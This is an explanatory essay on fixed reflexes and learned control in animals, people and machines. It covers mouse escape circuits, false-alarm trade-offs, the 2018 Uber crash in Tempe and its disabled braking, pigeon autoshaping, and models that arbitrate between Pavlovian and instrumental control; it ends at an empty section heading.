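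A made-up example shows how an unreliable connection can act as a filter. Suppose each signal from the colliculus has a 20% chance of getting through, and a cell in the periaqueductal grey fires if at least three signals arrive within a short time. If a passing cloud causes five signals, the cell fires with a probability of about 6%. If a hawk causes four times as many, the probability is about 79%, nearly fourteen times as high.

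Newer work from the same laboratory adds a second stage. Yaara Lefler and colleagues recorded the electrical activity inside single cells while mice explored a light platform floating on air and ran to a shelter when threatened. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) reports that cells in the upper part of the periaqueductal grey were silent during exploration but needed thousands of times less input to fire than cells in other brain areas. Some fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed where it was. Recordings from hundreds of neurons at once showed that the decision to run depended on how many cells fired, not on how strongly any one cell fired.

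In the made-up example, a cloud would set off about 6 of 100 such cells and a hawk about 79. A rule that required 40 active cells would almost never confuse the two, provided the cells erred independently. Lefler and colleagues do not yet know how many cells it takes to trigger a real escape. They found that the cells respond alike to threatening sounds and sights, so information about what the threat is has been lost by this stage.

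The threshold for triggering the response probably varies, even though the response itself may be fixed. Lefler and colleagues suspect that hunger and surroundings adjust the threshold from one moment to the next. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, point to constantly active inhibitory neurons within that region. Further upstream, *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* describes inhibitory neurons in the thalamus that dampen the superior colliculus. High activity in these neurons prevents escape, and low activity may make it more likely. Experience can also change the threshold. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* describes mice that learn to stop fleeing from looming shadows.

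### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can fail by missing a danger or by firing without one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. When danger is rare, false alarms accumulate faster than most people expect.

Suppose the fetch robot faces a real danger in one of every 10,000 decisions. Its trigger detects 99% of dangers and fires by mistake in only 0.1% of safe situations. A million decisions then include 100 dangers, and the trigger catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 decisions are safe, but 0.1% of them, or about 1,000, set off the reflex anyway. Of about 1,099 firings, only 99 are real:

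99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

If the robot makes one decision per second, it stops for a false alarm about once every 17 minutes and meets a real danger less than once every two and a half hours. A designer could reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold or having the robot wait for a second detection before braking.

| Trigger, over a million decisions | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of firings that are real |
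|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Higher threshold (90% detection, 0.01% false alarms) | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Original threshold, two detections in a row | 98 | 2 | 1 | 99% |

The full improvement in the last row depends on the two detections failing independently, but a plastic bag that looks like an obstacle in one camera frame will probably look like one in the next. The second detection also takes time, during which the danger keeps approaching.

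Which trigger is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. The higher threshold avoids 900 needless stops but misses nine more dangers, so it is better only if a miss is less than 100 times as bad as a needless stop. For a robot that might knock a person down the stairs, a miss is surely worse than that, so the first trigger is better even though 91% of its firings are false alarms.

More generally, if p is the probability that the danger is real, the reflex should fire when

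p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, firing is the better choice once the danger is more than about 0.1% likely. Mice face the same trade-off, since they can't look for food or mates while they hide in a shelter. The choice is harder for a car at speed, because sudden braking can itself cause a crash.

### Delayed and disabled braking in the Tempe crash

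On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's recordings.

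| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and, finally, bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | The system places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The system places a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
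| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but whenever the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. A trigger based on the growth of her image would not have required classifying her, but on an ordinary street it would also have reacted to parked cars and lamp posts on every bend.

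Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second the system held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber told the investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

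Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. The late recognition and the limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more. Simple arithmetic on the NTSB's figures suggests that, with that limit in place, braking from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, while braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the start would have cut it to under 20 mph.

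Uber relied on the operator to catch what the system missed, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards the centre console, and a phone account in the operator's name was streaming a television show. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

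The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which braking command to follow if both systems sent one.

Volvo later simulated what its brake would have done, using 20 versions of the woman's path and walking speed. The brake came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the result is probably optimistic. Still, the NTSB found that switching off the factory brake without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's brake available during automated driving, allowed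 its own system to brake hard to make a collision less severe, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

### Emergency braking in 2026

Automatic emergency braking is now on nearly every new car in the United States. In December 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported that 20 manufacturers had kept a 2016 promise to install it on at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes a modest requirement, under which a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. Many current systems do much better.

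In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a federal standard that would demand far more, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in the dark. A trade group of carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

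Higher speeds make false alarms harder to avoid because the car must start braking earlier. To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a must start when the time to contact is at least v/(2a). At 7 metres per second squared, that is 0.8 seconds at 25 mph but 2 seconds at 62 mph. Two seconds before contact, the obstacle's image is smaller, and the driver may still be about to steer round it.

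On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving its automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency explains in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It also asks for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

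The public figures on false activations are mostly counts of complaints. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation, opened in 2022, into unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla cars. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency had 300 reports when it opened the investigation, then received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem, and NHTSA judged the remaining hazard low.

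The fall in complaints is large enough to suggest a real improvement, though drivers may also have got used to the problem and stopped reporting it. Complaint counts are not enough to calculate a false alarm rate like the 0.1% in the worked example, because nobody knows how many needless stops went unreported or how many decisions the cars made. They also don't show whether Tesla's updates made the cars miss more real dangers.

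## Pavlovian control, where a learned prediction calls up a fixed response

A mouse needs no experience to run from a looming shadow, but many signs of danger differ from place to place. A creaking stair may mean a cat in one house and nothing in another. Pavlovian responses let an animal use such cues because it learns which cues trigger the response, while the response stays fixed.

In a Pavlovian experiment, a bell might come before food whatever the dog does. In an instrumental experiment, the food comes only if the dog acts, for example by pressing a lever. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, describe the learning of a prediction with a simple rule. After each trial, the animal updates its prediction v by

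v ← v + η(r − v)

where r is what actually happened and η is the learning rate. For the fetch robot and its squeaking door, with r = 1 for a collision and η = 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 after one collision, 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten.

This rule doesn't include the robot's actions or choose its response, because the designer has already set the robot to brake and reverse when v is high. Suppose someone parks a trolley behind the robot. When the door squeaks, the robot reverses into the trolley. The crash raises v, so the robot reverses even more readily at the next squeak, whereas an instrumental learner would learn to reverse less.

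### Pigeons that lose food by pecking

The clearest experiments on this conflict use food. Dayan and colleagues point out that food nearly always makes an animal approach, whereas a threat can make it withdraw, freeze or attack. This makes it harder for experimenters who use threats to know beforehand which act to penalise.

In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, and then gave pigeons grain whether or not they had pecked the key. Lewon and Domjan (2026) report in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons did not reliably start pecking if the grain came before the light or at unrelated times.

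Williams and Williams (1969) lit a key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, but a single peck at the key cancelled the grain for that trial. A pigeon that never pecked the key would have been fed every time. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine kept doing it. Psychologists call this result negative automaintenance.

One objection is that the pigeons pecked because each peck switched off the light. The light normally went off just as food arrived, so its going off might have become rewarding. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by leaving the light on after a peck. The pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66% of trials.

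In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds never approached or pecked at food. The chicks still approached a lit key that came before food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but not when the key came before sand. This rules out a history of getting food by pecking as the cause of the chicks' response, though such a history might explain why adult pigeons peck at a sign of food.

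The penalty has some effect. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave eight pigeons a red key that cancelled food when pecked and a white key that didn't, with food equally frequent on both. All eight pecked the white key substantially more, and their pecking shifted when the colours swapped roles. Williams and Williams found that when a key that cancelled food lit up at the same time as one that didn't, pigeons moved their pecks to the second key. Instrumental learning could therefore redirect the pecks but couldn't stop them in most of these birds.

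Sanabria and colleagues later ran a similar experiment and saw far less pecking. They kept the light on for a fixed time, but Schwartz did too, so that alone probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that the birds differed, and one pigeon in the 1969 experiment did collect more than 90% of its food. In their simulations, pigeons that gave a weight of 0.9 to the attraction of the key kept pecking, while those that gave it 0.2 soon stopped. They tuned the model by hand, so the simulations show only that individual differences could explain the conflict.

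### Raccoons, pigs and chicks

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows, shop displays and television, and *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes problems they had in training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They rewarded a raccoon with food for dropping coins into a metal box. The raccoon was slow to let go of a single coin, and when it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, much as raccoons handle crayfish.

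Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and at first did it quickly. Over weeks or months, they began to drop the coins, push them with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. About a fifth of the chickens trained to peck a plastic capsule off a slide began dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, which earned them nothing.

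The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". In Pavlovian terms, the coin or capsule had come to predict food, so the animals began to treat it like food. Dayan and colleagues suggest a possible reason the problem appeared late. Early in training, an animal may choose by considering what each action will lead to, which makes it obvious that playing with the coin delays the food. Once the task has become a habit, the animal no longer looks ahead, and the Pavlovian urge has less to overcome. The Brelands were reporting on their business and had no control groups, so their cases are better evidence that such drift happens than of its cause.

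Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested a similar failure in a controlled experiment. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, had to reach a familiar food cup in a straight runway. The cup always moved in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks it moved twice as far as they did, so walking 10 centimetres towards the cup widened the gap by 10 centimetres. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away and letting the cup catch up. For the other chicks the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

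Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. In some groups the cup moved alone, and in others all the visible surroundings moved with it.

| What moved | Success when the cup moved twice as far as the chick | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| Cup and surroundings | 22% | 94% |

When Hershberger then kept the cup still, all four groups reached it on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks that had failed could walk well enough and wanted the food. Most of the chicks in the "35%" group at one stage learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. They later got worse because they began turning towards the cup too early and chased it away. The most successful chick in the "22%" group sidestepped along the runway with its head up, looking above the food. If it lowered its head in the wrong place, it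 chased the cup like the others.

Researchers often cite this as Pavlovian approach, but Hershberger proposed that a chick chooses what it wants to see grow larger, and its legs automatically make the correction that normally brings the object closer. On the reversed runway, this correction increases the distance instead. Both explanations involve an approach movement that barely changed over ten days of failure, but they differ on whether a prediction of food is needed to start it. The experiment could not show which is right because it did not test an attractive object unconnected with food.

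### Why some ways of avoiding danger are easy to learn

In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning*, Robert Bolles (1970) applied similar reasoning to danger. He rejected the idea that wild animals learn to avoid predators by trial and error, for the same reason as in the example of the rabbit and its first wolf. He proposed that each species instead has a small set of innate defences, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, and that fear largely restricts an animal to these. An animal therefore learns an avoidance act quickly only if the act belongs to this set or closely resembles something in it.

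This would explain why rats readily learn to run out of a box when a warning comes before a shock, but often struggle to learn to press a lever to avoid the shock. The textbook page *decline of old assumptions* cites Seligman's example of pigeons, which have difficulty learning to peck a key to avoid a shock. Pigeons peck readily at a sign of food, and often keep pecking even when it loses them the food, but pecking is a feeding response that fear does not trigger.

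When the required act is also the innate defence, it is hard to tell how much the animal has learned about it. A rat may run when the warning comes because it has found that running prevents the shock, or because the warning frightens it. An experiment can separate these explanations only if the innate defence makes the outcome worse. Dayan and colleagues found few such experiments with punishment. They mention a report that squirrel monkeys punished for biting a restraining leash tended to bite it more.

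### The blending equation

Dayan and colleagues model the conflict by giving each system a share of control. With the Pavlovian weight ω between 0 and 1, each action gets a score:

propensity = (1 − ω) × instrumental value + ω × Pavlovian urge

This works as an arbiter, but it adds the two signals before the agent chooses, whereas Brooks's robots use suppression. In the original version, the instrumental part is an action's value minus the average. The average is the same for every action, so subtracting it doesn't change which one scores highest.

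Suppose somebody has cleared away whatever the fetch robot used to hit behind the squeaking door. Driving through is now worth 0.6 and withdrawing is worth 0, but the squeak still produces an urge of 1 to withdraw. The two scores are

approach = (1 − ω) × 0.6 + ω × 0 = 0.6 − 0.6ω

withdrawal = (1 − ω) × 0 + ω × 1 = ω

Withdrawal wins when ω > 0.6 − 0.6ω, or ω > 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. More generally, the fixed response wins when ω exceeds D/(D + U), where D is how much the learned controller prefers the other action and U is the strength of the urge. If U were only 0.2, ω would have to exceed 0.75.

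The model does not always choose the higher score. It turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(approach) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × (approach − withdrawal)))

A larger μ makes the agent follow the higher score more strictly. The last column below uses μ = 5.

| ω | Approach score | Withdrawal score | Probability of approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 80% |
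| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 3% |

The same equation reproduces the pigeons' behavior. Holding back earns 1 and pecking earns 0, while the urge to peck equals v, the amount of food the pigeon has come to expect. At ω = 0.2, a simulated pigeon ends up holding back on about 95% of trials. At ω = 0.8, if the pigeon expected food every time, pecking would score 0.8 and holding back 0.2, so it would nearly always peck. But pecking cancels the food, which lowers v and weakens the urge, so the pigeon ends up holding back on nearly 40% of trials.

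The pigeon's mistake thus weakens the prediction that causes it. This may not happen with fear, because an animal that withdraws doesn't find out whether the harm would have come, so its prediction of harm can stay high.

Dayan and colleagues also applied the blend to a simulated maze in which food lay inside a fence and a light that had previously signalled food came on elsewhere. At low ω, the agent went to the food. As ω rose, it went to the light first from more and more starting points, and eventually from almost all of them. The researchers compare this with Köhler's observations of dogs that had to go around a fence to reach food. Dogs released far from the food ran around the fence, but those released close to the food ran straight at it and got stuck.

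The best fixed ω for avoiding danger depends on how much delay is acceptable. Mahajan and colleagues simulated an agent that crossed a grid with painful squares to reach a goal, and compared fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 over 1,000 attempts. The agent suffered the least pain at 0.5 but needed more steps than at 0.1. At 0.9 it was so reluctant to move that it lost track of the goal, and it did badly on both pain and steps because an attempt ended only at the goal. In another environment, with three routes of differing painfulness, raising ω made the agent safer up to about 0.7. These results also raise the possibility of varying ω with uncertainty instead of fixing it.

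### Pressing and holding back in people

Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012) used a go/no-go task to look for the same conflict in people. Participants saw pictures and had to learn by trial and error whether to press a button or hold back after each one. Some pictures offered a chance to win money, and others carried a risk of losing it. If a prediction of reward encourages action and a prediction of loss discourages it, holding back to win money and pressing to avoid losing it should be harder than the other two combinations.

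| Type of picture | Best choice | Pavlovian urge | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press to win | Press | Press | Few errors |
| Hold back to win | Hold back | Press | Pressing |
| Press to avoid losing | Press | Hold back | Holding back |
| Hold back to avoid losing | Hold back | Hold back | Few errors |

Dorfman and Gershman (2019) report in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* that people do make these errors. They measure the bias as accuracy on "press to win" trials minus accuracy on "hold back to win" trials. Someone who gets 90% of the first kind right and 70% of the second has a bias of 20 percentage points, whereas a purely instrumental learner should have none. The bias shrank with practice in their own two online experiments, which included 185 and 129 people in the analysis.

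*A clash of values* (2015) found that pictures of snakes, threatening faces, faces of another racial group, and guns strongly biased people's choices. The bias helped or hurt them depending on whether it suited the task. A model with competing Pavlovian and instrumental values described the results. Pictures that people rated as more dangerous generally had a larger influence. Guns are too recent for evolution to have prepared people to fear them specifically, so at least some of these triggers must come from experience or culture.

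### Could sensitivity to punishment explain the same behaviour?

An agent that withdraws too often may just be very sensitive to punishment. Suppose approaching earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 3 the other time. Its average value is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, as in the example of the squeaking door. An instrumental learner that counts punishment at four times its size gets 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 and withdraws. A blended agent with ω = 0.5 and a full-strength urge usually withdraws too, so an observer can't tell from this choice alone which kind of agent made it. If sensitivity to punishment fully explained the excess withdrawal, a designer could replace the Pavlovian layer with a larger penalty in the reward.

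Sensitivity to punishment and a Pavlovian urge to hold back predict different behavior when a person must act to escape punishment. Suppose pressing the button leads to a loss of 1 on 20% of trials and holding back leads to the same loss on 80%. The average results are −0.2 and −0.8, so pressing is better by 0.6. A person who counts losses four times as heavily sees an advantage of 2.4 and should press more reliably. A Pavlovian urge to hold back makes pressing less reliable, which matches the errors people make. Sensitivity to punishment also can't explain why people press when they should hold back to win a reward.

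This reply rules out the simplest instrumental explanation, but a learner could also be biased in how it updates its values. Dorfman and Gershman cite work by Swart and colleagues, whose participants learned faster from rewarded presses than from rewarded holding back, and more slowly from punishment after holding back than after pressing. Someone who learns this way will be slow to discover that holding back is causing the losses, even without a Pavlovian urge at the moment of choice. Swart and colleagues found that this learning bias accounts for at least part of the pressing bias, so fitting ω to such errors alone can overstate the Pavlovian share of control.

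Unlike a learning bias, which needs some history of actions and outcomes, a Pavlovian urge can appear before the agent has ever tried the act. Woodruff and Starr's experiment with force-fed chicks comes close to testing this for food, because the chicks made feeding movements at the key although such movements had never brought them food. The human go/no-go errors are weaker evidence for a separate Pavlovian system, since participants learn about the cues and the button at the same time.

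## Arbitration by controllability and uncertainty

An agent with a fixed Pavlovian weight gives its withdrawal response the same share of control on its first day in a building as after a year there. When the fetch robot is new, it has little experience of driving on after the door squeaks, so holding back is sensible. After several hundred safe trips, a weight of 0.5 still gives the Pavlovian response as much influence as everything the robot has learned about driving through.

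The best fixed weight also differed between environments when Mahajan and colleagues compared weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in a maze with three routes, a world with a moving predator and a maze with painful walls. An arbiter that adjusts the weight could avoid this problem, but it needs a signal to guide the adjustment. Researchers have proposed two signals: how much the agent's actions affect what happens, and how much the results surprise it.

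### Two predictors of reward

Dorfman and Gershman assume that the brain predicts reward in two ways. The Pavlovian predictor learns one reward rate for each cue, θₛ, and the instrumental predictor learns one for each combination of cue and action, θₛₐ. The instrumental predictor can represent everything the Pavlovian one can and more, but it has to divide the same experience among more estimates. If the fetch robot has met a certain door ten times and driven through five times, each instrumental estimate rests on five cases and the Pavlovian estimate on ten. With so few cases, a chance difference in reward can easily look like an effect of the action.

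In their theory, the brain trusts each predictor according to how probable it is that the predictor describes the environment correctly. The Pavlovian weight ω is the probability that the environment is uncontrollable, given the data D seen so far. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(uncontrollable | D) / P(controllable | D) = [P(D | uncontrollable) / P(D | controllable)] × [P(uncontrollable) / P(controllable)]

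Each P(D | …) is an average over all the reward rates possible under the predictor's prior. The instrumental predictor allows for more patterns of results, so it gives each pattern a lower probability. When both predictors fit equally well, the simpler one has the higher P(D | …). This effect is called the Bayesian Occam's razor.

Suppose both predictors start with every reward rate equally likely and ω at 0.5. A person then sees the same cue eight times, pressing a button on four trials and holding back on the other four.

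| Results | P(D \| uncontrollable) | P(D \| controllable) | ω afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two presses and two holds pay off | 1/630 | 1/900 | 0.59 |
| All four presses pay off, and no holds do | 1/630 | 1/25 | 0.04 |

Eight trials are enough to establish control in the second case, but evidence for a lack of control builds up slowly. After 80 trials with the same even split, ω would be only about 0.79.

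The model doesn't need to repeat the whole calculation after every trial. It keeps the logarithm of the odds, L, and updates it with each outcome r, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

ΔL = r log(θₛ / θₛₐ) + (1 − r) log((1 − θₛ) / (1 − θₛₐ))

ω = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose L is 0 and the probability of reward is 0.5 according to the Pavlovian predictor and 0.8 according to the instrumental predictor. Receiving a reward then lowers ω from 0.5 to 0.38, whereas receiving none raises it from 0.5 to 0.71. The blending equation uses the new ω.

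The theory predicts that people make more Pavlovian errors when their actions have little effect on the outcome. It also predicts that these errors fade with practice in a controllable task, because people with more data are less likely to mistake luck for an effect of their actions.

### Experiments that change the degree of control

Dorfman and Gershman tested this with a go/no-go task in which people could win money but not lose it. One coloured square paid 75% of the time for a press, and another paid 75% of the time for holding back. Pressing for a third square, the decoy, paid 50% of the time in the low-control condition and 80% in the high-control condition. The model has a single ω for the whole environment, so the decoy should change how people respond to the other two squares. They measured the bias only on those two.

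The bias towards pressing was larger under low control in both experiments. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, at 0.31 standard deviations when different people did the two conditions and 0.18 when the same people did both. Model comparison gave a clearer result, because in both experiments a model with a changing weight almost certainly described most participants better than one with a fixed weight.

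The main analysis excluded about 30% of the recruits for inaccuracy, including anyone who pressed on more than 70% of the trials that required holding back, so it left out some of the people with the strongest bias. *Sense of control buffers against stress* also notes that the decoy changed how often people won, not just how much control they had. Dorfman and Gershman answer one version of this objection. If the extra rewards for pressing had made people press more, the bias would have been larger under high control, but they found the opposite.

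Losing control does not always strengthen Pavlovian bias. In *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control*, participants who received only sham brain stimulation showed no stronger bias when the researchers took control away. That task included losses, and participants noticed that they had less control. In an earlier study that did find a stronger bias, participants had not reported feeling less in control. People's beliefs about their control may therefore matter as well as how much control they have.

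### Frontal theta activity and age

In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (2021), Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh looked for brain activity that varies with ω. They reanalysed electrical recordings from 34 people and brain scans from 30 others, who had all done go/no-go tasks with wins and losses. Theta activity, a rhythm of four to eight cycles per second, was weaker over the middle of the frontal cortex when the model's ω was high. Earlier studies had linked this rhythm to suppressing Pavlovian responses, so the brain may exert more control when it estimates that actions matter. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers inferred ω from people's choices. In the scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with ω, although most earlier work had linked that region to having more control.

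Their results for losses are less clear than those for wins. As ω rose, people pressed more readily for pictures that offered a win, but their bias on pictures that threatened a loss did not change. The researchers suggest that most people began by expecting something good from every picture, so the Pavlovian urge at first favoured pressing even under threat. In the scanning study, the bias on loss pictures did shift from pressing to holding back between the first and last 40 trials. Still, these studies give better evidence that a lack of control strengthens approach than that it strengthens withdrawal.

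Raab, Goldway and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents flexibly adapt action selection based on controllability inferences*, gave 90 people aged 8 to 27 a similar game with tickets instead of money. In one half of the game, the right choice brought the better result 80% of the time, while in the other half the chance of the better result was 50% whatever they did. Across all ages, the Pavlovian bias was greater when participants had no control (p = 0.01).

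The researchers then split the participants into 30 children, 30 adolescents and 30 adults. Only the adolescents, aged 13 to 17, showed a significant difference in bias between the two halves. But direct comparisons of the adolescents with the children (p = 0.036) and with the adults (p = 0.039) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.017 for multiple comparisons, and the effect of age disappeared when the researchers treated age as continuous. The claim that adolescents adjust most is therefore tentative. The adults showed no significant change (p = 0.57), which counts somewhat against the theory, although an effect as small as Dorfman and Gershman's could easily go undetected in a group of 30.

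The order of the two halves also mattered. People who started without control sharply lowered their Pavlovian weight once they gained control, but people who started with control kept a low weight after losing it. This fits the worked example above, in which evidence of control takes effect much faster than evidence of no control.

### Surprise as the arbiter's signal

Mahajan and colleagues use a simpler signal. After each step, their agent takes the size of its latest prediction error, |δ|, and adds it to a running average, Ω:

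Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α) Ω + α_Ω α |δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Here α is the learning rate for the action values, α_Ω slows the averaging, and κ converts the average into a weight, which the last step caps at 1. In the main simulation, α was 0.1, α_Ω was 0.6 and κ was 6.5, so each new error made up 6% of the average. Suppose Ω is 0.1, which makes ω 0.65. A collision that produces an error of 0.5 raises Ω to 0.94 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.124, and ω to 0.81. Ten steps with zero error then bring ω down to about 0.43.

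Psychologists call this kind of running average Pearce-Hall associability. Studies of fear learning have found that it correlates with sweating and with activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. It takes little computation, but it measures surprise of every kind, so an unexpected reward makes the agent more cautious, just as an unexpected injury does.

The running average also starts at zero in the simulations, because the researchers had no principled way to choose another value. A new agent therefore has no Pavlovian caution until something surprises it. A designer would have to start the average higher for a robot that might meet a staircase on its first trip.

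Another weakness of the formula is that ω falls once the robot can predict exactly what happens at the top of the stairs, because its errors there are small. The drop is as dangerous as ever, and the robot's safety now depends mainly on its learned values being correct. This may be acceptable for an animal that has learned to avoid a familiar cliff, but it makes associability a poor basis for arbitration when a reflex has to work after the learned controller fails.

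### The simulated worlds

The main simulation was the grid with painful squares described earlier, where 0.5 was the safest of the three fixed weights but slow. The goal was worth 1, each painful square carried a penalty of 0.1, and one move in ten slipped sideways. The variable weight was almost as safe as 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. It settled at 0.42 rather than near zero because the slips kept producing errors that learning could not remove.

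That comparison somewhat favours the variable weight, because Mahajan and colleagues searched for good values of α_Ω and κ in each environment, using a score that combined pain and steps, but tried only three fixed weights in this one. A fixed weight of about 0.4 might have done nearly as well, and the results don't show how much of the benefit came from varying the weight. The researchers call their claim "modest" because they claim only that suitable values exist for each environment, not that any values will work. Their results held for a range of values near the ones they chose.

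The case for a variable weight is stronger when the world changes. In one test, Mahajan and colleagues moved the goal to another corner after 500 of 1,000 attempts. The agent with a variable weight found the new location efficiently, while the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept more rigidly to its earlier behaviour. In another test, the agent started in a painful place and could choose to stay still. With a fixed weight it often remained there, but with a variable one it overcame its fear response and reached the goal. The researchers suggest that chronic pain and anxiety may similarly involve a failure to reduce fear once the environment becomes predictable.

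In a T-shaped maze, fear can keep an agent from learning the value of a larger reward. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward meant crossing a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm was still slightly better, and a purely instrumental agent chose the two arms about equally often. With a higher fixed weight on the danger reflex, the agent chose the smaller reward more often, and the squares leading to the larger one gained less value because the agent visited them less.

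Mahajan and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a separate memory for pain limits losses that a later reward would otherwise outweigh. Whether it is an advantage depends on what the pain represents. If the patch stands for a risk of breaking the fetch robot's gripper, giving up the larger reward may be wise, but if it stands for a scratch, the robot loses a good route to avoid trivial damage. The researchers ran this maze only with fixed weights, so their results don't show whether a variable weight would uncover the hidden reward.

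In comments published with Mahajan and colleagues' paper, a reviewer objected that a weighted blend is not safe in any strict sense, because a large enough expected reward will outweigh the fear. For example, at a weight of 0.42 and an urge to withdraw of 1, the agent tends to approach whenever the learned advantage of doing so exceeds 0.72. The reviewer also suspected that an ordinary learner with larger penalties would do as well in the grid. Mahajan and colleagues accept that it might, and do not argue that a separate fear system is necessary.

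### Jellyfish and electric shocks

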